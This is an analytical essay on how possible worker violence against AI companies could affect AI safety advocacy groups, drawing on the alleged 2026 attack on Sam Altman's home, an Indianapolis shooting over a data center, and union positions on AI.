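# How labor-driven anti-AI militancy could affect AI safety advocates

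## AI safety advocates, organized labor and the three questions

Labor-driven militancy against AI means sabotage, threats or violence against AI companies, people or equipment by people angry over lost work or pay. It does not include lawful strikes and protests. Little of it has happened so far, but the prospect matters to AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign or do research to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Although they would probably take no part in it, they criticize the same companies that angry workers criticize, they have started to work with unions, and some of them work for the companies.

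### Who the AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocates worry most about existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the early funding for work on this risk came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good.

Most advocates have worked quietly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the traditional approach as an "inside game" in which safety researchers took jobs at the leading AI companies, and others went into government or joined think tanks that lobby for caution. The results included a 2023 executive order on AI from President Biden, a British government institute that tests AI models, and testing rules in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Some activists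 also suspect that insiders improve the companies' reputations while development continues as before.

PauseAI holds street protests calling for a global halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its protesters sign a code of conduct that includes a pledge of nonviolence, partly for tactical reasons: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause." Transformer reported that the group also forbids its members any illegal activity.

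Stop AI split from PauseAI over whether to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted illegal civil disobedience and founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune (2026), "I kicked them out." Stop AI describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, which led to three arrests in February 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI's written proposal lists mass job loss alongside human extinction among the harms a ban would prevent, so at least one safety group already campaigns on workers' grievances as well as its own.

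In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people, though this was only an allegation. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but reporters still focused on the protest groups as a whole, including the one that had expelled Kirchner.

### What organized labor wants from AI

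The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of unions in the United States. Its 65 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026).

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler spoke about AI in strong terms for much of 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, she said that if executives meant to use AI to replace workers and leave them with nowhere to go, "absolutely you're gonna have a revolution", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. She meant this as a warning to employers, and proposed that they avoid such a reaction by including workers in decisions. In April, at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, she called a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Later that month she made her best-known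 statement, that unregulated AI is the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Headlines left out the word "unregulated". She added that unions are "anti-greed", not anti-technology.

On that occasion she gave examples from the workplace: software that tracks workers' movements and penalizes "time off task", firing by app, and the use of workers' data without consent. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% said a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. Only 7% said their employers had disclosed that AI was monitoring them.

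The AFL-CIO set out its formal position on AI at its June convention in Minneapolis. In *Resolution 7* (2026), delegates demanded that working people decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. They adopted eight principles, including stronger bargaining rights, guardrails on harmful uses at work, copyright protection, transparency, and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight addresses extinction or loss of human control. The delegates also wrote that "Big Tech billionaires" were pushing AI into every corner of the economy against the wishes of working people. That is close to AI populism, the view that AI is a wealthy elite's project, forced on an unwilling public.

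Not all unions see it this way, and money is a large part of the reason. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centers accounted for all the growth in American nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. Electricians and carpenters get that work. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and the American Federation of Teachers trains teachers in AI with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August an official of an electrical workers' local defended data centers in the *New York Times*. The president of an office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. At the June convention, several leaders told Axios that they opposed a moratorium on new data centers.

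Some of those leaders are now at odds with their own members. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file workers pushing back against union officials who embrace AI. The AFL-CIO seems an unlikely source of sabotage, since it has put its effort into bargaining, state legislation and elections. Sabotage seems more likely to come from members who think their union has betrayed them, or from people who have no union.

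### Where the aims overlap

Unions want a say over how employers use AI, while safety advocates want limits on systems that could become dangerous no matter who uses them. They agree mostly about pace. A union that wants time to bargain and a researcher who wants time to test can both support slower development, and both resent the industry's lobbying against regulation. A safety–labor coalition, in which the two work together on a law, a statement or a campaign, rests on that common ground, and the first examples already exist.

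Beyond that point, the two sets of demands soon diverge. Halting the training of more powerful models would still let employers use today's models to cut jobs. A union could win everything it wants on surveillance, retraining and layoffs while AI companies kept building systems that safety advocates think could kill everyone. A halt strict enough to satisfy PauseAI would also probably deprive the building trades of some of the best work they have had in years.

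Organized labor and AI safety advocates sometimes use the same words for different concerns. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, said in an AFL-CIO press release that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." Safety advocates could agree with that statement. But when the AFL-CIO announced a press conference on the "existential risks that AI poses to workers", it listed lost or worse jobs, unsafe workplaces, and threats to privacy and civil rights.

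### The jobs, and the doubt about the cause

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, according to a November 2026 report by two nonprofits, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarized in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the missing workers "aren't being laid off"; companies never hired them. The entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI heavily, but barely changed in the wider economy. This suggests that AI played a part, though the researchers also named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. RAISE US is unlikely to be biased against AI, since its partners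 include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. In a study from the asset manager Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI declined by 6.7%, and by far more among service workers, but the study detected no effect on employment. AI is probably holding down some pay and some hiring, but nobody has yet shown how much.

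Militancy may depend more on what people believe about job losses than on what economists can show. The form of the loss also matters, because someone a company never hired has no workplace to strike and no union to restrain or represent them.

### How grievance might become violence

One theoretical account from terrorism studies tries to explain how this sort of discontent could lead to attacks. It focuses on AI's effects on society, while most research on AI and terrorism focuses on violent people using AI as a tool. It sorts the resulting grievances into three domains: the economy (lost work, concentrated wealth, the burden of data centers on their neighbors), state power (surveillance, military use, a failure to regulate), and personal life (isolation, lost identity, direct harm from chatbots).

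An "accountability gap" connects them. When a company automates a job, so many managers, vendors and programmers are involved in the decision that the worker cannot say who made it. Anger then falls on whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a local politician who voted for a data center, or the building itself. The speed of automation makes this worse, because labor law, retraining and the courts take years or decades to adjust. Earlier research on political violence found that grievance escalates most consistently where people think they have no lawful way to seek redress.

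This is a theory, not a measured effect. It rests on historical analogies, such as the English Luddites who broke knitting machines from 1811, and on a few recent cases that courts have yet to decide. It is not meant to predict when violence will come or how much there will be. Hundreds of millions of people have some such grievance, yet fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. The theory accounts for this by treating grievance as a necessary but not sufficient condition for violence. That is reasonable, but it gives up most of the theory's value as a forecast, because a condition that hundreds of millions of people meet can't be used to predict whether there will be two attacks or two hundred.

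The theory is more useful on the position of safety advocates. It treats fear of extinction as a separate grievance from lost work because the harm still lies in the future. Both grievances are directed at the same companies and people, so the target of an attack does not reveal the motive. The author also argues that an attacker would not have to distort mainstream safety writing, which already describes a catastrophe, assigns responsibility for it and admits that governments are failing to prevent it. The attacker would only have to add his own conclusion that peaceful means have run out. Advocates reject that conclusion, and PauseAI's whole program depends on its being false. But a hostile commentator can still link their writing to an attack using only real quotations. The author warns governments and companies against making that link, because treating safety groups or unions as extremists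 would close off more of the lawful routes.

### Blame, targeting and coalition

Would people blame AI safety advocates for violence by angry workers? Blame by association means holding a group responsible for an act it did not commit or encourage, because it shares a target, a vocabulary or an ally with the person who did. Somebody will make this accusation after any attack, so an angry post by an industry lobbyist would be weak evidence of wider blame. Stronger evidence would be officials investigating safety groups that have no link to the attacker, legislators or donors dropping those groups, or a fall in public support for their proposals in polls. The worry would be weaker if journalists and politicians distinguished the groups from the attacker and the groups' work continued as before.

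Targeting is nearly the opposite danger, that militants might see safety advocates as part of the enemy. They could point to the movement's wealthy donors and to the researchers who work inside AI companies. A committed AI populist may see little difference between a billionaire who builds AI and a billionaire's foundation that funds work on its risks. Threats against safety researchers or nonprofits would be evidence of this, especially if the person making them gave this view as the reason. An attack on a company that employs safety researchers would be weak evidence, since the attacker may not know or care what they do.

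The last question is what advocates gain and risk by allying with unions, parts of which may radicalize. Evidence of a gain would be a law or public commitment that safety groups could not have won alone. The risk is harder to observe in advance because it depends on what an ally's most extreme members do later. Researchers who study protest movements call part of this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Militant workers could make safety advocates look reasonable by comparison, or could discredit everyone who had appeared publicly with them.

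The public record of 2026 contains no clear case of a worker attacking an AI company over a lost job, so there is no direct test of how such an attack would affect safety advocates. The violence on record had other alleged motives, including fear of human extinction in the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and anger over a data center in Indianapolis.

These cases are still useful evidence if we consider how each differs from a labor attack. An alleged attacker who feared extinction shares the advocates' vocabulary and target, so people would probably blame advocates more readily than they would after an attack by a laid-off clerk. If the first attack did advocates little damage, the clerk's would probably do little as well, but if the first hurt them badly, the effect of the clerk's would remain uncertain. A shooting over a data center has much less in common with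 advocates and is closer to the labor case, though the grievance is about a neighborhood rather than wages. There is even less recent evidence on the coalition question. Better evidence comes from the union men who turned to bombing in 1910 and the allies who had vouched for them.

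## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Around 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Prosecutors say that less than an hour later, the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Security guards confronted the man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and police arrested him there. No one was hurt in either incident. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, so the prosecution's account of what he did and why is still an allegation.

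### The document, the charges and the plea

Police found a document on Moreno-Gama titled "Your Last Warning". According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, it advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and purported addresses, and called for others to join his movement. In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama emailed a version to his former college in Texas the same day.

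Federal prosecutors charged him on April 13 with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. State prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Those carry penalties from 19 years to life, the Associated Press (2026) reported when he entered his plea on May 5.

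The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" in WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026), and has since said he was in acute psychosis at the time. His parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said she had no evidence of that. Courthouse News quoted her describing him as "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". The dispute bears on blame as well as on the sentence. If Ward is right, anything the suspect read about AI explains less of the attack, though it may still explain why he chose Altman.

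As of July 8, 2026, Moreno-Gama still faced both prosecutions. A judge had set a preliminary hearing in the state case for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which sends some defendants to treatment instead of trial, but Ward said the defense was not pursuing it for now.

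In a separate incident on April 12, someone reportedly fired shots at Altman's house. Police arrested two people and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### Why the alleged motive was extinction and not lost work

The writings that prosecutors and reporters have quoted are about extinction. The federal complaint says the document refers to humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name published posts about the same fear, although the FBI said it still had work to do on that material. Before the attack, he told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race", as Abrams (2026) recounts in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech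 Violence*. On the chat platform Discord, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes him calling the course of AI "a race to the grave".

Nothing in those passages concerns wages or layoffs. He had a part-time job at a pizzeria and was attending community college. Even his lawyer says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI. Both sides therefore seem to agree that he feared AI, and to disagree on whether that fear or illness led him to go to Altman's gate.

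Moreno-Gama discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the podcast's hosts, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, whom many people online treated as a folk hero. That killing had nothing to do with AI. Moreno-Gama feared extinction, but he seems to have borrowed at least his language from popular anger at corporations.

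The people who cheered the attack also came mostly from outside the safety movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people in AI safety rushing to condemn it while Reddit and Instagram users, some under their full names, joked about it and asked where to donate for bail. These comments are only a sample and can't show how common the feeling was. But the people cheering seemed to care more about Altman's wealth and power than about superintelligence, and a laid-off worker who attacked an AI executive could expect at least as much approval from them.

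### What he had to do with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the group said none contained an explicit call to violence, but that one had been "ambiguous". A post from December 3, 2025, drew the most attention: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It sounds like a threat in hindsight, but anyone trying to get people to a demonstration could have written it.

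PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group and had not attended its events. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore of the American branch said that the public chat server is open to anyone and separate from the channels her branch uses to organize. PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that people don't associate it with extreme views. But Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding", so he was never vetted. Such vetting can control who speaks for a group, but reporters may still find an attacker's name in its public chat.

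Stop AI says he also joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting. If this is accurate, it is the best evidence that the movement did not encourage him. It also shows the limits of such a rule, which kept violent talk off the forum but, if the charges are true, evidently didn't change his mind.

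These accounts come mostly from the two groups themselves, which have an obvious interest in making the contact look slight.

### The earlier disappearance of a Stop AI founder

The attack probably did the groups more harm because it was not the first such story. Five months earlier, OpenAI had gone into lockdown over alleged threats by Sam Kirchner, who, unlike Moreno-Gama, was a leader of a safety group.

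In November 2025, Kirchner assaulted a Stop AI member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence, according to a Stop AI statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cites an *Atlantic* report that he said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Stop AI said the member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. The group blocked his access to the money, told the police and expelled him. Its members met him later that day, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They did not think he was an immediate threat.

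On the morning of November 21 they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had left his phone and laptop behind, and missed a court hearing that day over his part in blocking OpenAI's doors. Stop AI then warned the security teams of the major American companies working on superintelligence and put out a public statement to reach anyone it had missed. At least one safety advocate outside the group also phoned companies. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but callers had told police otherwise. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and police warned that he might be armed. He was still missing in April 2026, and the threats remain unproven.

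The episode supports both sides of the later argument. A founder of a group committed to nonviolence allegedly abandoned that commitment, and his belief that OpenAI was about to kill everyone he loved seems to have been part of the reason. But his colleagues knew him well enough to notice a change, and they alerted the police and companies they regarded as a danger to humanity. Nobody at PauseAI or Stop AI seems to have known Moreno-Gama that well.

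### Who blamed the "doomers", and how soon

The accusations began within two days. On Sunday, April 12, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X: "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. At a news conference on Monday, Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. She did not say whose rhetoric she meant in the remarks the paper quoted.

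Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member" and the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions". Everything PauseAI has said about Moreno-Gama conflicts with the first claim. In the second, Tan criticizes the movement for its rich donors, which is unusual for a prominent investor because the same complaint is a staple of AI populism. After an attack, safety advocates could evidently hear it from both AI populists and investors.

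On May 1 RealClearMarkets published a more careful opinion piece, which accepted that some questions about AI safety are legitimate but suggested that "apocalyptic framing" might now be dangerous in itself.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has made the most developed case that warnings of extinction can lead to violence, and she began before the attack. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". After Kirchner disappeared, she argued in Techdirt that when prominent people say extinction is close and particular companies are causing it, any sacrifice, including prison or somebody else's life, looks small compared with everyone's death. In her account, most followers will never act on this, but some are young, anxious and looking for a purpose, their community keeps raising the moral stakes, and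 eventually one of them acts. She told Goldman that this can happen "even without explicit calls for violence", and she granted that Elmore was "never advocating violence".

Weiss-Blatt also quotes statements that are hard for advocates to dismiss. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said that a criminal record doesn't matter if "we're going to be dead here pretty soon". A month earlier, his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had written that if AI developers were treated with precaution proportionate to the danger they pose, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025.

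In a milder case, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. It did so when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that people should respond to the companies' race by going to the labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

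### How safety advocates answered

Condemnations of the attack came at least as quickly as the blame. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The nonprofit was behind a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause and is the largest single funder of PauseAI. PauseAI had condemned the attack by Sunday, when The Decoder quoted its statement in *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that "nothing hurts your cause more."

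PauseAI also complained, as quoted in The Verge, that "a handful of commentators" had used the incident to make the whole movement look dangerous or extremist. Elmore had flown to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebombing, and she spent the following days alternating between lobbying, which she was proud of, and denying a connection to the suspect. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said that some of the group's members were anxious about being linked to the attack.

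Sizemore reached the opposite conclusion to Weiss-Blatt about what the groups should do. She thought nonviolent organizing had become more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer similarly argued that political organizing gives righteous anger a more structured outlet. It pointed to the climate movement, which has told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, without the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people.

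It is plausible that nonviolent organizing steers people away from violence, but these two cases give that idea mixed support. Kirchner had as much nonviolent organizing to do as anyone in the movement, and he allegedly turned against nonviolence anyway. Moreno-Gama had access to two groups and hardly took part in either. Nobody can count the people whom a protest or a local chapter has kept from violence, so the effect could be large even though we can't observe it. Kirchner's case does show that an organization can notice a dangerous member and warn others, which scattered anonymous readers can't do for each other.

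Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, was more willing than most to accept some responsibility. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was not appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He said preventing radicalization therefore had to be "an active, ongoing effort". He accepted part of Weiss-Blatt's point but did not concede that people should stop making the arguments.

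### Does the link show causation or encouragement?

Moreno-Gama was not a member of PauseAI in any ordinary sense, and even membership would not show that PauseAI caused the attack. People who already fear extinction are the most likely to join a server about it, so his 34 messages don't establish whether the group influenced him or he arrived with his mind made up. Evidence of influence would be a change in his views after he joined, traceable to what he read or heard there. His tone did harden over time, according to eWeek, but other things could explain a change over two years, including rapid progress in AI and, if his lawyer and parents are right, the onset of a serious illness.

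Encouragement would require someone in the movement to have told Moreno-Gama, or people like him, that violence was acceptable. Krishnan used the word "incite", and American law defines incitement as speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Nothing that critics have quoted from PauseAI comes close to that, and Moreno-Gama got the opposite message on Stop AI's forum. Reichstadter's remark about bullets and Sherman's about burning down labs are much worse, and a group that tolerated such language would deserve part of the blame if a follower acted on it. But no one has shown that Moreno-Gama came across either remark.

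The evidence is weakest, and the disagreement most serious, on the role of the rhetoric itself. Weiss-Blatt claims only that extinction warnings make violence more likely. This could be true even if nearly everyone who hears them stays peaceful, since an attack takes only one person out of millions. The climate comparison shows that existential warnings don't reliably produce attackers, but not that they never do. It would be odd to insist that Moreno-Gama's beliefs about extinction had nothing to do with his alleged choice of target.

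But if warnings are to blame in this weak sense, AI company leaders share the blame with the safety groups. Altman told a Senate hearing that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, cites both and argues that apocalyptic language may be worsening violence, whether it comes from critics or from the companies' own leaders. After Altman responded to the attack by calling for less heated rhetoric, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had made it heated in the first place. Anyone who blames only the "doomers" has to explain why the same prediction is reckless when a protester makes it and responsible when a chief executive does. The most likely explanation is that protesters also demand that the companies be stopped, but that is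 an ordinary political demand.

Some advocates called the blame a double standard for a different reason. They argued that when someone murders a politician or a commentator, Americans usually blame a deranged individual and not everyone who shares his opinions. That seems right as a principle, but the public can't be relied on to follow it, since environmentalists have been associated with "ecoterrorism" for decades because of a small number of attacks. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with those seeking regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the latter.

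Critics suggest that anyone who sincerely believes AI threatens humanity with extinction would have to consider violence, since killing one person to save billions would seem justified. Advocates reply that this reasoning ignores most of the effects of an attack. It would discredit the people trying to slow AI down, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and push AI toward military secrecy, where neither the public nor other countries could oversee it. Other companies would also keep building AI if one executive died. Someone who fully accepts the extinction argument therefore still has good reasons to reject violence. The weakness of this reply is that it relies on frightened people to judge political consequences calmly, which is probably why the groups also prohibit violence outright.

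If a laid-off worker who had never written about extinction or joined a safety group's server carried out an attack, people who blamed safety advocates could only point out that the advocates opposed the same target, or that they had signed a statement or appeared at an event with the worker's union.

Official action was narrower than the commentary. The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or coerce officials, but he was talking only about this defendant. Krishnan's accusation came from inside the White House, but it was a post on X, not an investigation or an order. In June, San Francisco police were considering whether Moreno-Gama had had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according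 to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and police had not publicly tied her to any group. If she turned out to be an active member of one, the distinction between the suspect and the movement would become much harder to defend.

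## The Indianapolis shooting and violence with other motives

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. The shooter left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson has no part in building AI, and the note did not mention extinction. If people blamed safety advocates even for this shooting, they would probably also blame them for an attack by an angry worker.

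### The shooting and the investigation

On April 1, 2026, a city commission approved Metrobloks' plan to build a data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighborhood in Gibson's district (Good Morning America, 2026). Gibson supported the project, which some residents had fought for months. The shots came five days after the vote, at about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hit. In Indy Politics' *Gibson Speaks Out After Targeted Shooting*, he said he first thought the noise was breaking glass and realized only in the morning that bullets had struck the house.

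Indianapolis police led the investigation with help from the FBI, and the authorities described the attack as isolated and targeted. Police had arrested nobody by April 7, according to The Washington Times (2026), and no arrest seems to have followed. Abrams, the extremism researcher, noted in Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that the note was the only immediate sign of a motive. Its three words show that the shooter wanted people to connect the shots with data centers, but the shooter could have been a neighbor worried about electricity bills, someone who hates AI in general, or someone with a private grudge against Gibson.

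Nothing suggests that lost work was the motive. One argument for the data center was that it would create jobs, about 300 according to Gibson. After the shooting, he told Indy Politics that he still thought he had made the right decision, because the project "helps us move from blight to opportunity".

The council's minority leader condemned the violence, and Metrobloks called it unacceptable, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026). Neither seems to have blamed AI safety groups. This is some evidence that people don't automatically blame safety advocates when someone attacks a target connected with AI, but it is weak because there was no suspect to investigate. In San Francisco, reporters soon had a name and traced it to a PauseAI chat server. If police ever identify the Indianapolis shooter, and the shooter has an account on the same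 server, safety advocates could face the same questions again.

### Threats and arrests at local meetings

Opposition to data centers around Indianapolis had been widespread, but the shooting was the first time it turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). By September the tension was national, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described local officials facing threats and police arresting residents at public meetings. The threats are more worrying than the arrests, since police can arrest someone at a meeting just for refusing to stop talking.

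Most of this opposition is lawful, and it often succeeds. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed local politicians who had approved a data center. If grievances turn violent mainly where people see no lawful remedy, such victories should keep most opponents peaceful. The opponents in Martindale-Brightwood had just lost when the shooting happened, which fits that theory, but a single case with an unknown shooter is weak evidence.

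Safety advocates have their own reason to join campaigns against data centers, because fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training larger models. If they join, they will work alongside people they haven't vetted, in disputes where some officials already receive threats.

### Attacks over lost work

None of the attacks that extremism researchers have grouped together in 2026 has been shown to be motivated by job losses from AI. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) places the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks in a longer series. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut power to nearby arms factories. A few days earlier, authorities in Rome had detained a suspect accused of planning terrorist acts and allegedly inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a campaign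 against technology from 1978 to 1996. Earlier in the year, a German group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without power. It had previously sabotaged a Tesla factory out of opposition to Elon Musk.

These look like attacks on industrial society or on the people who run it, since someone who tries to bring down an electricity grid is not trying to get a job back.

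But researchers could easily miss an attack by a laid-off worker. Lubrano says that nobody has built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that many records misclassify them. Even Kaczynski is often classified as an environmentalist. If a former warehouse employee smashed the machines that had replaced him, police would probably record it as vandalism by someone with a grudge against his employer, and researchers looking for an anti-technology ideology might never hear of it.

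There may also be a lot of quiet sabotage. Futurism reported that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI, which could mean anything from deliberately damaging it to refusing to use it. If some of these workers are damaging systems because they fear for their jobs, this is already labor-driven militancy, though in its mildest form.

Extremists who haven't lost jobs themselves might also take up the workers' cause. In August 2025, Lubrano warned that job losses might prompt anarchists and eco-terrorists to do more to publicize their message (reported in Combs, 2025, *Anti-tech extremism*). An attack by such extremists would probably harm safety advocates less, because the public would already have a group to blame. When a lone attacker has no known group, people look for an explanation, and in April some of them blamed the "doomers".

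| Incident (2026) | Stated or alleged motive | Reported link to a safety group | Who was blamed, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots at Gibson's home | Opposition to data centers, judging only by the note | None | An unknown attacker, by officials and Metrobloks |
| Attack on Altman's home | Fear of extinction, according to prosecutors | The suspect posted in two groups' public forums but had no role in either | "Doomers", by a White House adviser and some investors |
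| Threats and arrests at data center meetings | Opposition to local projects | None | No blame of safety groups reported |
| Sabotage near Bourges and in Berlin | Opposition to technology, in Lubrano's account | None | An anarchist cell and Vulkangruppe, by Lubrano |

### How commentators merged the cases

Within weeks, commentators were treating several of these incidents as one event. The Week's *AI*, a roundup of opinion, put the shots at Gibson's home, the firebomb at Altman's and the gunfire near Altman's house two days later into one paragraph about a backlash that had "turned violent". Nolan was more careful, saying it was unclear whether the later gunfire had anything to do with Altman, so one of the three incidents may have had no connection with AI.

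The same roundup then described young people as driving "the 'Stop AI' movement", meaning opposition to AI in general. But Stop AI is also the name of the nonviolent protest group, and readers who had just read about bullets and firebombs could easily have thought the phrase meant that group.

Academics also grouped the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks together, though for different reasons. An expert panel at George Washington University presented them as one threat that was starting to materialize, according to the Program on Extremism's *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism*. Lubrano, who spoke on the panel, sees them as signs of a broader rise in anti-technology extremism. That may be right about San Francisco, but a three-word note is weak evidence for grouping Indianapolis with it. Lubrano himself says that much of the opposition to data centers comes from their social and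 environmental harms and has nothing to do with extremism.

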